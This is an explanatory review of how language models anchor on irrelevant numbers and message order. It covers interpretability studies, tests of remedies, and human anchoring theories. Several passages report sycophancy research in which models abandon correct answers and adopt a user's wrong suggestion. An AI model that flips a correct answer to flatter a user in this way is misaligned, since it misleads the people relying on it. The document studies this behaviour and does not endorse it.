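Replacing or deleting a message can show that it affects an answer, but not how the effect passes through the model's layers. Researchers can study this in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, mainly with three methods. They use attribution to estimate how much each part of a prompt contributes to the probability of an answer. In activation patching, they copy internal values from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes. In circuit localization, they look for a small set of connections that carries most of an effect.

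### Dividing an answer among the parts of a prompt

The simplest way to measure a sentence's contribution to an answer is to delete the sentence and see how much the answer's probability changes. However, the change can depend on what else is in the prompt. A Shapley value, a measure from game theory, accounts for this by averaging the contribution of one part of the prompt over every order in which the parts could be added.

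Suppose a prompt about the bicycle can include a description and the friend's $900, and we want to explain the probability of the answer "$600". These invented figures are natural logarithms of that probability, so adding 1 multiplies the probability by about 2.7:

| Text in the prompt | Log-probability of "$600" |
|---|---|
| The question only | −6 |
| The question and the description | −4 |
| The question and the friend's $900 | −5 |
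| All three | −2 |

The friend's remark adds 1 without the description and 2 with it, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.5. The description adds 2 without the remark and 3 with it, so its value is 2.5. The two values add up to the whole rise of 4.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) applied a similar measure to six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. The prompts followed the wheel-of-fortune experiment, with five new questions about the makeup of the United Nations and anchors 55 points apart. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability of each possible answer from 0% to 100% instead of asking for one estimate. High anchors raised Gemma-2B's average estimate by up to 36 points, compared with 4 to 10 points on most questions for GPT-Neo-125M. On the original question about African countries, Llama-2-7B's average rose by 63 points, more than the distance between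 the anchors. Valencia-Clavijo left that question out of the overall scores, suspecting that the model had seen the original experiment in training.

For the attribution, Valencia-Clavijo split each prompt into four parts (the opening scene, the comparison, the request for an estimate and the number) and tested all 16 combinations of these parts. In Gemma-2B, the number's average contribution was significantly larger for the high anchor in nine of ten comparisons. In GPT-Neo-125M, it was significantly smaller for the high anchor in eight of ten, although high anchors usually raised that model's estimates.

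This mismatch can arise because the score averages the number's contribution over all 101 possible answers. A number that made every percentage more likely by the same factor would get a high score without changing the estimate. A better test would compare the number's contribution to answers near the anchor with its contribution to the other answers.

Valencia-Clavijo calls the measure a Shapley value, but the formula gives equal weight to every combination of the other parts, which makes it a Banzhaf value. The two are identical for a prompt with two parts, as in the bicycle example. With four parts, Banzhaf values don't always add up to the total change.

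In conversations, attribution can also miss an early message that influences the response through later ones. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline's AI agent that told a customer that travel insurance would provide a full refund. Standard attribution pointed to the preceding message, which only confirmed the cancellation, and missed the customer's earlier explanation that the reason was medical. Tracing the influence back one message at a time raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94% across four models. Similarly, standard attribution might give a friend's $900 little credit for a model's second estimate if the $900 acted mainly through the first estimate.

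### Copying values from one run into another

In activation patching, a researcher might run a model on the bicycle prompt with and without the friend's $900. The researcher then copies the vector at one position and layer from the run without the number into the run with it. If the estimate falls from $550 towards $400, the replaced vector carried some of the anchor's effect.

Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the vector can also produce the effect. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) copied values in both directions between prompts with and without a user's opinion. Copying from the prompt without the opinion reduced sycophancy in a Llama model by 36%, and copying the other way raised it to 47%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show what the copied values represent.

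Huang and colleagues used a different version of the method on Llama-3.1-8B, with ten questions on which models had shown anchoring. They added noise to selected tokens, including the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. They then restored one internal value at a time and measured how far this brought the model's next-token probabilities back to what they were without the noise.

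Restoring values at the anchor's position helped only before the middle layers, and the anchor did not clearly matter more than the question's subject. The model's own reply of "Higher" or "Lower" barely mattered. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is "shallow", meaning it happens mainly in the early layers.

A more ordinary explanation of the result is that attention has already copied information about the number to later positions. Restoring the original position then makes little difference, even if later layers still use the number. Huang and colleagues did not track the final position separately, so their experiment shows roughly when the number's own position stops mattering, not when the number's influence ends. Like the measures in their main experiment, this measure ignores the direction of the change.

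### Connections that carry an anchor's effect

Each transformer layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, followed by a feed-forward block that processes each position separately. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked for the connections between these components that carry an anchor's effect. They studied Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each before and after chat training.

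The study turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions, each with nine options that included the correct answer and both anchors. For one question, the correct answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49. A sentence about a slot machine introduced the anchor. The control prompt kept that sentence but replaced the number with a string of X's with the same number of tokens. The rest of the sentence therefore could not explain the shift, although it might in SynAnchors.

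Before softmax turns a model's scores into probabilities, each possible token has a raw score, or logit. Owusu and colleagues measured anchoring with a single quantity:

logit difference = score of the correct option − score of the anchor option

High anchors lowered the log odds of the correct option against the anchor option by an average of 0.31 in Llama before chat training and 1.41 in its chat version. A fall of 1 divides the odds by about 2.7. In Qwen, the average falls were 2.29 before chat training and 7.10 in the chat version. Low anchors had a smaller effect in all four models.

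The logit difference captures only part of anchoring, because it leaves out the other seven options. In Llama's chat version, high anchors moved the average estimate by only 2.3% of the range between the lowest and highest options. Across questions, that movement correlated only weakly (0.18) with the change in the logit difference.

Patching every connection separately would take too many runs, so the researchers estimated each one's importance. They multiplied the change in its value between the two prompts by the sensitivity of the logit difference to that value. To test the resulting circuit, they ran the control prompt, kept the top-ranked connections as they were, and replaced all the others with their values from the anchored run:

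share recovered = (difference with the circuit − difference in the anchored run) ÷ (difference in the control run − difference in the anchored run)

If the logit difference is 3 in the control run, 1 in the anchored run and 2.6 with the circuit, the share is (2.6 − 1)/(3 − 1), or 0.8. A share above 1 means the logit difference with the circuit overshoots the control value.

Ranking connections worked better than ranking whole components, such as individual heads. The effect therefore seems to depend on routes through the network more than on a few "biased" parts. These are the shares recovered by the top 5% of connections, when the researchers identified the circuit under the same conditions or different ones:

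| Model and anchor tested | Circuit from the same model and anchor | Circuit from the opposite anchor | Circuit from the model's other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, low | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen chat, low | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Llama, low | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama chat, low | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Qwen, high | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Qwen chat, high | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Llama, high | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
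| Llama chat, high | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Random sets of the same size recovered almost nothing. Within each model, the circuits for low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their connections, and Owusu and colleagues conclude that they form a largely shared pathway. Results from the two models without chat training support this well, since each anchor's circuit worked about equally well for the other anchor. The evidence from Qwen's chat version is weaker, because its high-anchor circuit overshot on low anchors and its low-anchor circuit recovered less than half of the effect of high anchors. The researchers capped each share of the effect recovered at 1 when averaging, which hides the overshoot.

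Circuits transferred poorly between a model's two versions mainly when the anchor was low. When the anchor was high, a circuit from the other version worked about as well as one from the opposite anchor. Chat training may therefore change the most important connections more for some anchors than for others.

The location of the effect also depended on the model. In Llama, the important connections started mostly in the earlier layers, which matches Huang and colleagues' result for the same model. In Qwen, they started mostly in the middle and later layers, so anchoring is not "shallow" in every language model.

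All of these results come from tests where a model chose between nine lettered options. A model that writes its own number, perhaps after some reasoning, might use different connections.

### Numbers printed on images

In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, Shalankin (2026) printed text such as "Rate this image as 8/10" on 700 street photographs and asked models to rate their visual appeal from 0 to 10. Without reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B gave exactly the printed rating whenever it was 2, 4, 6 or 8. The text reads like an instruction, so the model may have been following it rather than anchoring on the number. Other wordings, such as "Another person rated this 8/10", also shifted ratings in the three models Shalankin tested with them, but a bare "8/10" had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B.

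Shalankin used probes, simple classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal values, to find where five of the models represented the number. In four models, the probes' accuracy leveled off at layer 12 or 14, out of 33 to 43 layers. The layers that best predicted the rating of the same image without a number were later, between 16 and 29. Shalankin reports this gap for all five models, but in Gemma-3 both points were at layer 34.

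In most of these models, a probe can fully read the number at an earlier layer than those that best represent the image's quality. But this shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Finding the layers where the number changes the rating would require an intervention such as patching.

### An earlier answer against a later message

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* has come closest to tracing this competition. It studied three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a user's stated opinion began to affect the final position around layer 12, several layers before the model settled on an answer. A small set of attention heads carried the opinion. In one experiment, the model first answered correctly, then switched to a wrong answer the user proposed. The researchers copied each head's output from just before the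 first answer to just before the second, to see which heads would restore the correct answer.

When the user gave an opinion after the model's first answer, eight of the ten most important heads were the same as when the opinion came in the opening message. A suggestion therefore seems to work through largely the same parts of the model in both cases. When the user asked only "Are you sure?", four of the ten matched. Several heads specific to this challenge encoded the model's original answer, and the researchers conclude that these heads suppress it.

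This experiment included only questions on which the model gave in, and it did not compare visible and hidden first answers. It therefore helps explain how a later message overturns an answer, but not Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models often keep an answer they can see.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found that just before the reply, the heads most closely linked to abandoning a correct answer gave extra attention to the user's doubt. Other heads spread their attention more evenly over the conversation. Adjusting the outputs of the linked heads reduced the share of correct answers that Llama-3.2-3B abandoned from 52% to 25%, so these heads affect the answer. However, the researchers selected them because they predicted giving in, so their focus on the latest message is weak evidence of how the model as a whole divides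 its attention. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found two heads with opposite effects in the small model Gemma-2-2b-it. One counteracted the bias towards recent text, and the other interfered with finding the right value.

Patching can also show what remains of a model's early reading of a text after later words rule it out. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, used sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." The deer seems to be what the man hunted until "ran" rules this out. After reading such a sentence, models were more likely to give the next sentence the structure that had been ruled out. Across 22 models, the effect was about three quarters as large as after a sentence in which the deer really was the object. The models computed the vectors for "the deer" before they reached "ran". Replacing those vectors removed almost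 all of the effect in the two largest models that Ding patched, which had 32 and 70 billion parameters.

Ding also tested statements that a later sentence corrected, which are more like the friend's withdrawn $900. The old value still influenced later predictions in eight of nine models. In most of them, the influence came through positions after the statement rather than from the statement itself. A withdrawn anchor may also persist through the text that follows it.

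None of these experiments traced a model's own numerical estimate against a later number. The circuit results for anchoring come from four models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, that answered single prompts without reasoning. Researchers outside the companies that make the leading closed models can't examine those models in this way.

Even models that behave identically can work differently inside. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained 75 tiny transformers on artificial texts that gave two values for the same fact. The correct value was always both the more recent and the rarer one, so a model could succeed by following either cue. All 75 were at least 99.9% accurate. On texts where the cues disagreed, models that differed only in their random training seed often responded differently, with large gaps in 13 of 25 training setups.

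## Tests of ways to reduce anchoring and order effects

Users can try to reduce anchoring and order effects by changing the prompt, removing text from the conversation or combining several answers. Developers can also train the model further. Researchers have tested all of these remedies, with very uneven results.

### Telling a model to ignore the anchor

In the preprint of *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 12 questions from a prediction game, such as what the temperature in Ottawa would be on Sunday afternoon. Each prompt contained a fact, in this case that it was 68°F the previous Sunday, and some also contained another player's prediction, either 60°F or 76°F. The models answered with no remedy and with each of four remedies: ignoring the prediction, reasoning step by step, stating general principles first, and reflecting on the answer.

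None of the four remedies worked reliably. Without a remedy, the gap between GPT-4o's average answers was 78% of the gap between the two predictions, averaged over the 12 questions. It was 88% with the instruction to ignore the prediction, 89% with step-by-step reasoning and 80% with reflection. The instruction to ignore the prediction also called its source an "expert", which may have made the instruction less effective.

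On 8 of the 12 questions, putting both predictions in the prompt brought GPT-4's answer close to the one it gave without predictions. On those questions, one prediction was above that answer and the other below it, so their effects could cancel out. On one of the other four, GPT-4 answered 6 with no prediction and 10 with both. A user would need to know the approximate unanchored answer to choose anchors that cancel out.

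Instructions can also make a model overcorrect. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested two models on 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. It compared each model's answers with those the same model gave when the prompt left out the person's race and gender. The table shows the average distance between the two sets of answers, measured as the change in the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes". A distance of 1.34 means the odds changed by a factor of about 3.8.

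| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender included, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Instruction to ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Instruction to answer as if it did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redacted version added to the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

All three remedies moved the answers further from those the models gave without the information. In a separate test on personal disputes, GPT-4.1 favored the user's side, but an instruction not to be sycophantic made it favor the other side.

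Showing the original model an answer from a fresh copy that had read only the redacted version did work. Both models tested mostly adopted that answer, and the distance fell below its level without any instruction. For the bicycle, this would mean deleting the friend's $900 and asking again in a new chat, rather than telling the model to disregard it. The method takes an extra call and more time, and someone has to decide what to delete. When the models wrote the redacted prompts themselves, they often left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender.

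### Does reasoning help?

Huang and colleagues also tested remedies on two small models, using their SynAnchors questions. These are the shares of questions that they counted as anchored:

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Request to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Relevant background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Extra turn to revise the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
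| Setting a standard first, then answering | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Only the last remedy clearly helped either model, and its effect depended on the type of anchor. When the anchor was a higher-or-lower question, the remedy lowered the share of questions with anchored answers from 38% to 19% in Llama and from 43% to 34% in Qwen. When the anchor was an irrelevant number, the share rose from 29% to 33% in Llama and from 35% to 50% in Qwen. Huang and colleagues see this remedy as support for using explicit reasoning against anchoring, but the results with irrelevant numbers are evidence against it.

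Models trained to reason had the lowest anchoring rates in SynAnchors, but they were also much larger than most of the others. Comparing a reasoning model with a similar model that doesn't reason gives better evidence. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison in simulated price negotiations. It measured how far the buyer's score fell when the seller was told to open with a high price. The buyer scores 0 for paying the highest acceptable price and 1 for getting the target price. If the buyer's and seller's targets are $100 apart, a drop of 0.4 means the buyer pays $28 more.

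| Buyer | Loss without a warning | Loss when warned of the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ, a model built from Qwen2.5, lost less than Qwen2.5 in both conditions. OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o only after a warning. The one-sentence warning also tells the buyer that the opening price is inflated, so part of the improvement is a sensible response to new information.

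*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found no reduction in bias from reasoning. It compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions from four model families on 30 business decisions covering six biases. On a scale from 0 to 1, bias was 0.031 higher with reasoning, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.010 to 0.074) included zero. Only five of the decisions tested anchoring, so reasoning might reduce anchoring even if it doesn't reduce bias overall. All seven models showed anchoring, with scores from 0.11 for Qwen3 with reasoning to 0.20 for Claude Haiku 4.5 without it.

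Kraishan also let the models reason for longer, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, but Claude Haiku 4.5 used only 620 on average and GPT-5.1 only 118. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of long reasoning. An instruction to repeat every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five decisions, but only by 0.015 on average, and with so few items this could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

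The tasks may explain part of the disagreement. A buyer with a target price can reason from that price as well as the seller's offer, whereas a model asked for an obscure quantity may have little information besides the anchor. Reasoning could even give a model a reason to follow a number that the prompt attributes to an expert. The kind of reasoning also differs between studies, from a request to think step by step to specially trained models. None of the studies varied these factors one at a time.

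### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve their accuracy by making several estimates and averaging them. Jhang tested a version of this in the November 2026 study that compared random and reliable sources. The model gave five estimates in a single reply instead of one, each with a weight for how likely it was, and software calculated the weighted average.

With random anchors, the five-estimate format lowered Qwen3-8B's anchoring index from 0.946 to 0.338 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.039 to 0.197. In this format, Qwen3-8B's typical answer was still 32% higher after a high anchor than after a low one, and gpt-oss-120b's was 17% higher. Neither comparison was among the study's planned significance tests. The one planned test of whether the format changed anchoring to random numbers, on Claude Sonnet 5.5, found no significant effect.

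The five estimates are not independent, because the model reads the anchor before all of them and reads each estimate before writing the next. Averaging can cancel errors in opposite directions, but not a bias that all five share. Asking for more numbers also changes the task. In a follow-up on probability problems, Jhang found that requesting weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Using a weighted average instead of a simple one changed those measures by less than 0.1 points.

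### A fresh context for each item

Having a model judge each item in a separate conversation prevents earlier verdicts from influencing later ones. Temkit recommends this, and suggests mixing items that deserve "yes" with items that deserve "no" when they have to share a conversation. Mixing helps only partly, because even a balanced history shifted the models' verdicts in Temkit's experiment.

Separate conversations can use fewer tokens than a single shared one. Suppose the instructions take 1,000 tokens, and each item with its verdict takes 200. Fifty separate conversations process about 50 × 1,200 = 60,000 tokens. If the same items arrive one per turn in a single conversation, the model reprocesses the instructions and all earlier items each turn, for a total of about 305,000 tokens. Caching lowers the price of the repeated text. Sharing a context saves tokens when all 50 items fit in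 one message, because the instructions then appear only once.

A fresh context works less well in an ordinary conversation, where earlier messages contain facts the model needs. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared answers based on a whole conversation with answers to its last message alone. Without the earlier messages, the average rating fell from 3.80 to 3.31 out of 4. The answer based on the whole conversation scored higher in 36% of cases and lower in 6%.

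Huang, Choshen and colleagues found that deleting only the model's replies, which keeps the facts the user gave, recovered part of the accuracy that models lose when a math problem arrives in pieces. But Li and colleagues found that deleting replies made results worse on coding tasks.

### Restating the facts

Another option is to repeat the facts. In experiments by Laban and colleagues, restating everything at the end of the conversation recovered about half of the loss from giving instructions gradually. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested this on questions that required searching for documents, and also tried repeating all the earlier facts in every message. These restatements could recover most or all of the loss, but only if the resulting message also worked well as a search query. A standard keyword search found less useful evidence with the full restatement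 than with the last piece of the original question.

Repeating all the earlier facts in every message also adds text quickly. If each message adds one new fact, six facts of equal length take up 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 facts' worth of text in the user's messages instead of six.

Restating the facts in the same conversation leaves the model's old guesses in the context window. Starting again with one prompt containing all the facts removes them. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) tested such resets with three models, four tasks and three starting points in the conversation. The reset beat the full conversation in 33 of the 36 comparisons, by an average of 15.9 percentage points. In one comparison, accuracy was 56.1% with the full conversation, 69.2% without the model's replies, 63.6% with the user's messages joined into one, and 75.7% with a reset.

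Some of these experiments used conversations in which the model had often failed, so they exaggerate the benefit of any alternative. On 100 coding conversations chosen without regard to whether the model had failed, the reset raised accuracy from 83% to 92%.

Someone still has to write the new prompt, and a person who summarizes the bicycle conversation as "estimated at $550, friend suggested $900" has kept both anchors. *MT-OSC* (2026) reports that condensing conversations automatically saved up to 72% of the tokens in conversations of ten exchanges, but the shorter text may still contain the anchors.

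### Training for consistent answers

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, trained a model to give the same answer whether the facts arrive together or in pieces. Before this training, Qwen3-8B solved 90.2% of a set of math problems when each was given in full, 87.4% when the pieces were listed in one message, and 65.9% when they came over several messages. Most of the loss therefore came from spreading the pieces over a conversation, which adds the model's own early replies.

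The method uses two copies of the model. One copy stays fixed and reads the complete problem. The other reads the conversation, including its own earlier replies, and writes a final answer. At each token of that answer, the method compares the two copies' probabilities for the next token:

mismatch = sum, over all possible next tokens, of p × ln(p ÷ q)

In this formula, p is the probability from the copy being trained, and q is the probability from the fixed copy. Suppose that after a misleading conversation the trained copy gives 60% to "$550" and 40% to "$400", while the fixed copy gives them 10% and 90%. The mismatch is 0.6 × ln 6 + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75. It would be 0 if the two copies gave the same probabilities, and training adjusts the trained copy's parameters to reduce it. Lin and colleagues applied this only to the final answer, because earlier replies cannot reflect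 facts that the user has not yet revealed.

After training on about 6,000 math conversations, the model solved 82.5% of the problems given in pieces and still solved 90.2% of the complete ones. Accuracy on the problems in pieces was 65.9% after ordinary training on example answers from the same conversations, and 72.8% with a prompting method called "reset-then-answer". The new training also helped with five other kinds of task, where the average score for instructions in pieces rose from 36.9 to 49.8. The math gain was much smaller in Qwen3-4B, at 1.7 points.

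In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used a similar method on models from four families with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The trained models performed 92–100% as well in conversations as they did when given all the information at once.

This kind of training adds no computation per answer, but it requires access to the model's parameters. It also makes the model consistent with its own answer to the complete prompt, whether or not that answer is right. If the complete prompt contains the friend's $900, the fixed copy's answer may be anchored too, and the other copy will learn to match that answer.

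### Averaging over orders

A user who doesn't know which order of facts is best can try several orders and average the answers. Two items have only two orders, so averaging over both takes only two calls. Christian and Mazor did this in their experiment on disputes, where each side's account came first in half of the prompts. Five items have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, so trying them all would take 120 calls.

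A random sample of orders gives a good approximation:

typical error of the average = standard deviation of the answers ÷ √(number of samples)

Suppose estimates of the bicycle's price have a standard deviation of $50 across orders. The average over 25 random orders will typically be within about $10 of the average over all 120. Reducing the error to $5 would take 100 random orders, because halving the error requires four times as many. These figures assume that orders can repeat, and the error is smaller if they don't. Moving the first item to the end after each call puts every item in every position once in five calls, but each item is always followed by the same one, except when it comes last.

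Averaging estimates over every order removes the effect of order, but not the effect of an anchor that appears in all of them. Suppose one of the five facts is the friend's $900, and the estimates range from $500 to $600 depending on where it appears. Averaging over all the orders might give $550, whichever order the user started with. If the model would say $400 without the friend's remark, the average is still $150 above that.

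Some messages also can't be shuffled. "He had a different bicycle in mind" makes no sense before the remark it corrects.

### Less bias or less responsiveness

A remedy should reduce the influence of irrelevant numbers while still letting valid facts and corrections change the answer. A model that always answered $400 would have an anchoring index of 0 and no order effects, but it would still answer $400 when told that the frame is cracked. Lou and Sun, Huang and colleagues, and Kraishan tested only whether their remedies reduced the influence of irrelevant numbers.

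Jhang's study came closest to testing both for anchoring. It compared random numbers with figures from a reliable source, and a separate experiment on everyday decisions included advice from someone who had reviewed the person's circumstances. Asking for five estimates weakened the effect of this useful advice in gpt-oss-120b and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash, although the advice still shifted their answers by more than 5 percentage points. In gpt-oss-120b, asking for five estimates also increased the influence of random numbers.

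Christian and Mazor's distance measure also detects lost responsiveness. Adding a redacted version to the same conversation removed any significant difference between demographic groups, which would count as success on the first test, but the models' decisions were much further from those they made without the demographic information. The remedy had therefore also changed how they judged the rest of the case.

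The experiments with gradual instructions partly test responsiveness, because a model cannot solve those tasks without using the later facts. Lin and colleagues also added wrong answers to math problems that were stated in full. A wrong solution in the assistant's turn cut the original model's accuracy from 90.2% to 33.0%, and a wrong hint from the user cut it to 63.1%. After training, accuracy was 89.3% with the wrong solution and 88.3% with the wrong hint. They also tested problems that required information from one of the model's earlier replies, to check that it had not learned to disregard them all. It solved 82.5% of these, the same as on the original problems.

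They did not test whether the trained model still accepts a user's correction when the user is right. Tran's experiment with trivia questions counted both the errors a model fixed and the correct answers it gave up, and the same method could be used here.

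## How people anchor, and where models differ

Several of these remedies come from research on people, and researchers often describe anchoring in models as human-like. Whether that description is accurate depends on how people anchor, which psychologists still disagree about.

Anchoring in people is well established. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which remained large after a correction for publication bias. The effect was smaller or absent for incidental anchors, which are numbers that people see but don't compare with the quantity they are estimating. Small models seem to differ, since irrelevant numbers often changed their answers in SynAnchors.

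### Adjustment that stops too soon

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. Jacowitz and Kahneman later suggested that this happens because people stop at the first value they find acceptable. Someone who thinks a bicycle is worth between $300 and $500 would stop near $500 after starting from $900, and near $300 after starting from $100.

If this is right, people who think harder should anchor less. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) reviews evidence that whether they do depends on where the anchor came from. Americans who estimate the boiling point of water on Mount Everest often start from 212°F, the boiling point at sea level, and adjust downwards. With such self-generated anchors, people adjust less under time pressure, when distracted or after drinking alcohol, and more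 when paid to be accurate. When an experimenter provides the anchor, payment has usually made no difference.

In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), Epley and Gilovich found that participants who explained their thinking mentioned adjustment only when they had generated the anchor themselves. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), they concluded that people adjust too little because they stop once they reach a plausible value. In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (2010), Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson argued that people also adjust from anchors they are given, but often don't know in which direction to adjust. When people did know, paying them for accuracy increased adjustment. However, *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence for the original theory's assumption that people move steadily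 in one direction from an anchor.

### Facts that fit the anchor

Adjustment also can't easily explain anchoring on a number that already seems acceptable. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, cite an experiment in which asking prices from $65,900 to $83,900 influenced valuations of a house listed at $74,900. They proposed selective accessibility instead. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer than 3,000 miles, people consider the possibility that it is 3,000 miles long, which brings to mind facts that suggest a long river. Those facts are then easier to recall when people make their own estimate.

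On this account, the facts cause the effect, not the number itself. To test this, Strack and Mussweiler asked people whether one dimension of a building was above or below a high or low number, such as whether the Brandenburg Gate is taller or shorter than 150 meters. People then estimated either the same dimension or a different one, such as the gate's width. Estimates after high and low anchors differed by 1.75 standard deviations for the same dimension and 0.24 for a different one. If the number alone mattered, the two gaps should have been similar.

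In another experiment, the anchor's effect reversed when the second question was about something very different. For example, people compared winter temperatures in Antarctica with −20°C or −50°C and then estimated winter temperatures in Hawaii. The higher anchors led to lower estimates. Both experiments had only eight people per group, so their results need replication.

A third experiment, with 67 people, measured response times. People took longer to compare a quantity with a plausible anchor than with an absurd one, but they then gave their estimate faster, as if they had already collected relevant facts. Absurd anchors, such as a length of 45,000 kilometers for the river Elbe, still influenced estimates, so it is unlikely that people anchor only because they take the experimenter's number as a hint.

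Later tests have been less favorable to the theory. Harris and colleagues (2019) failed to replicate a key result from *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, people named an example from the relevant category after the comparison, and the anchor did not bring matching examples to mind. *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* argues for a combination of the two theories. The evidence for anchoring is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of it.

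### Thinking only as long as it pays

Lieder and colleagues argue that stopping early can be rational because thinking takes time. In their model, a person repeatedly considers small changes to an estimate and is more likely to accept those that make it more plausible. The anchor would stop mattering after enough steps, but the person takes only the number of steps that best balances time spent against expected error.

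As a simplified example, suppose someone starts from the friend's $900, everything else they know points to $400, and each round of thinking halves the remaining error. Four rounds bring the estimate to $650, $525, $462.50 and $431.25, reducing the error by $250, $125, $62.50 and $31.25. If a round is worth the effort only when it reduces the error by more than $50, they should stop after three, at $462.50. If the threshold is $100, they should stop after two, at $525. Someone in a hurry has a higher threshold, so they should show more anchoring.

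Two experiments by Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) supported this prediction. People adjusted less when the penalty for taking time was higher, and more when the penalty for errors was higher. This held both for anchors they came up with themselves and for anchors they were given.

This explanation doesn't directly apply to a model that answers without reasoning, because such a model does the same amount of computation for each token however serious a mistake would be. A reasoning model can write more before it answers. An experimenter could test whether it does so when accuracy matters more, and whether the extra writing weakens the anchor.

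### Primacy and recency in one theory

Theories of anchoring usually concern a single number. In 1992, Hogarth and Einhorn published a more general theory, the belief-adjustment model, of how people revise a belief as evidence arrives. The current belief acts as the anchor, and each new item adjusts it:

new belief = current belief + weight × strength of the evidence

The belief is between 0 and 1, and the strength is between −1 (strongly against) and 1 (strongly for). The weight depends on the current belief:

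- for evidence against, weight = α × current belief
- for evidence in favor, weight = β × (1 − current belief)

Here α measures how sensitive the person is to negative evidence, and β measures how sensitive they are to positive evidence. The stronger the current belief, the more negative evidence weakens it and the less positive evidence strengthens it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) call this a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

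Suppose someone is 50% confident that the bicycle will sell for more than $500. The recent service has a strength of 0.6 and the dent −0.6, and α and β are both 1. If the service comes first, the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the dent then lowers it to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32.

| Order | Start | After the first fact | After the second fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, then dent | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
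| Dent, then service | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The final belief leans toward the later fact in both orders. Under Bayes' rule, two independent facts of equal and opposite strength would cancel out and leave the belief at 0.50. If both facts are favorable, the order makes no difference in this version of the model. Strengths of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, give a final belief of 0.84 either way.

Under the contrast rule, recency also grows as the facts conflict more. In the example, the two final beliefs differ by 0.36, but with strengths of 0.2 and −0.2 they would differ by 0.04. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found this pattern in people, and the recency persisted after training meant to help them with the task. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied an earlier version of the theory to professional auditors.

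The theory predicts primacy in other tasks. When people judge only once, after a short series of simple items, they may form a belief from the first item and then adjust it once for all the rest, which gives the first item extra weight. In a long series, people may tire and respond less to later items, which also favors the early ones. With a short series of complex items, the theory predicts recency even when people judge only at the end, because they tend to update their belief as they read each one.

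People therefore don't always favor the first value, and a model that favors the last one may be responding as people would. A fair comparison has to give people and the model the same task.

### Asch's adjectives

In a classic demonstration of primacy, published in 1946, the psychologist Solomon Asch had people form an impression of a person from a short list of favorable and unfavorable adjectives. The adjectives at the start of the list had more influence. The belief-adjustment model predicts primacy for this kind of task, with a few simple items and one judgement at the end.

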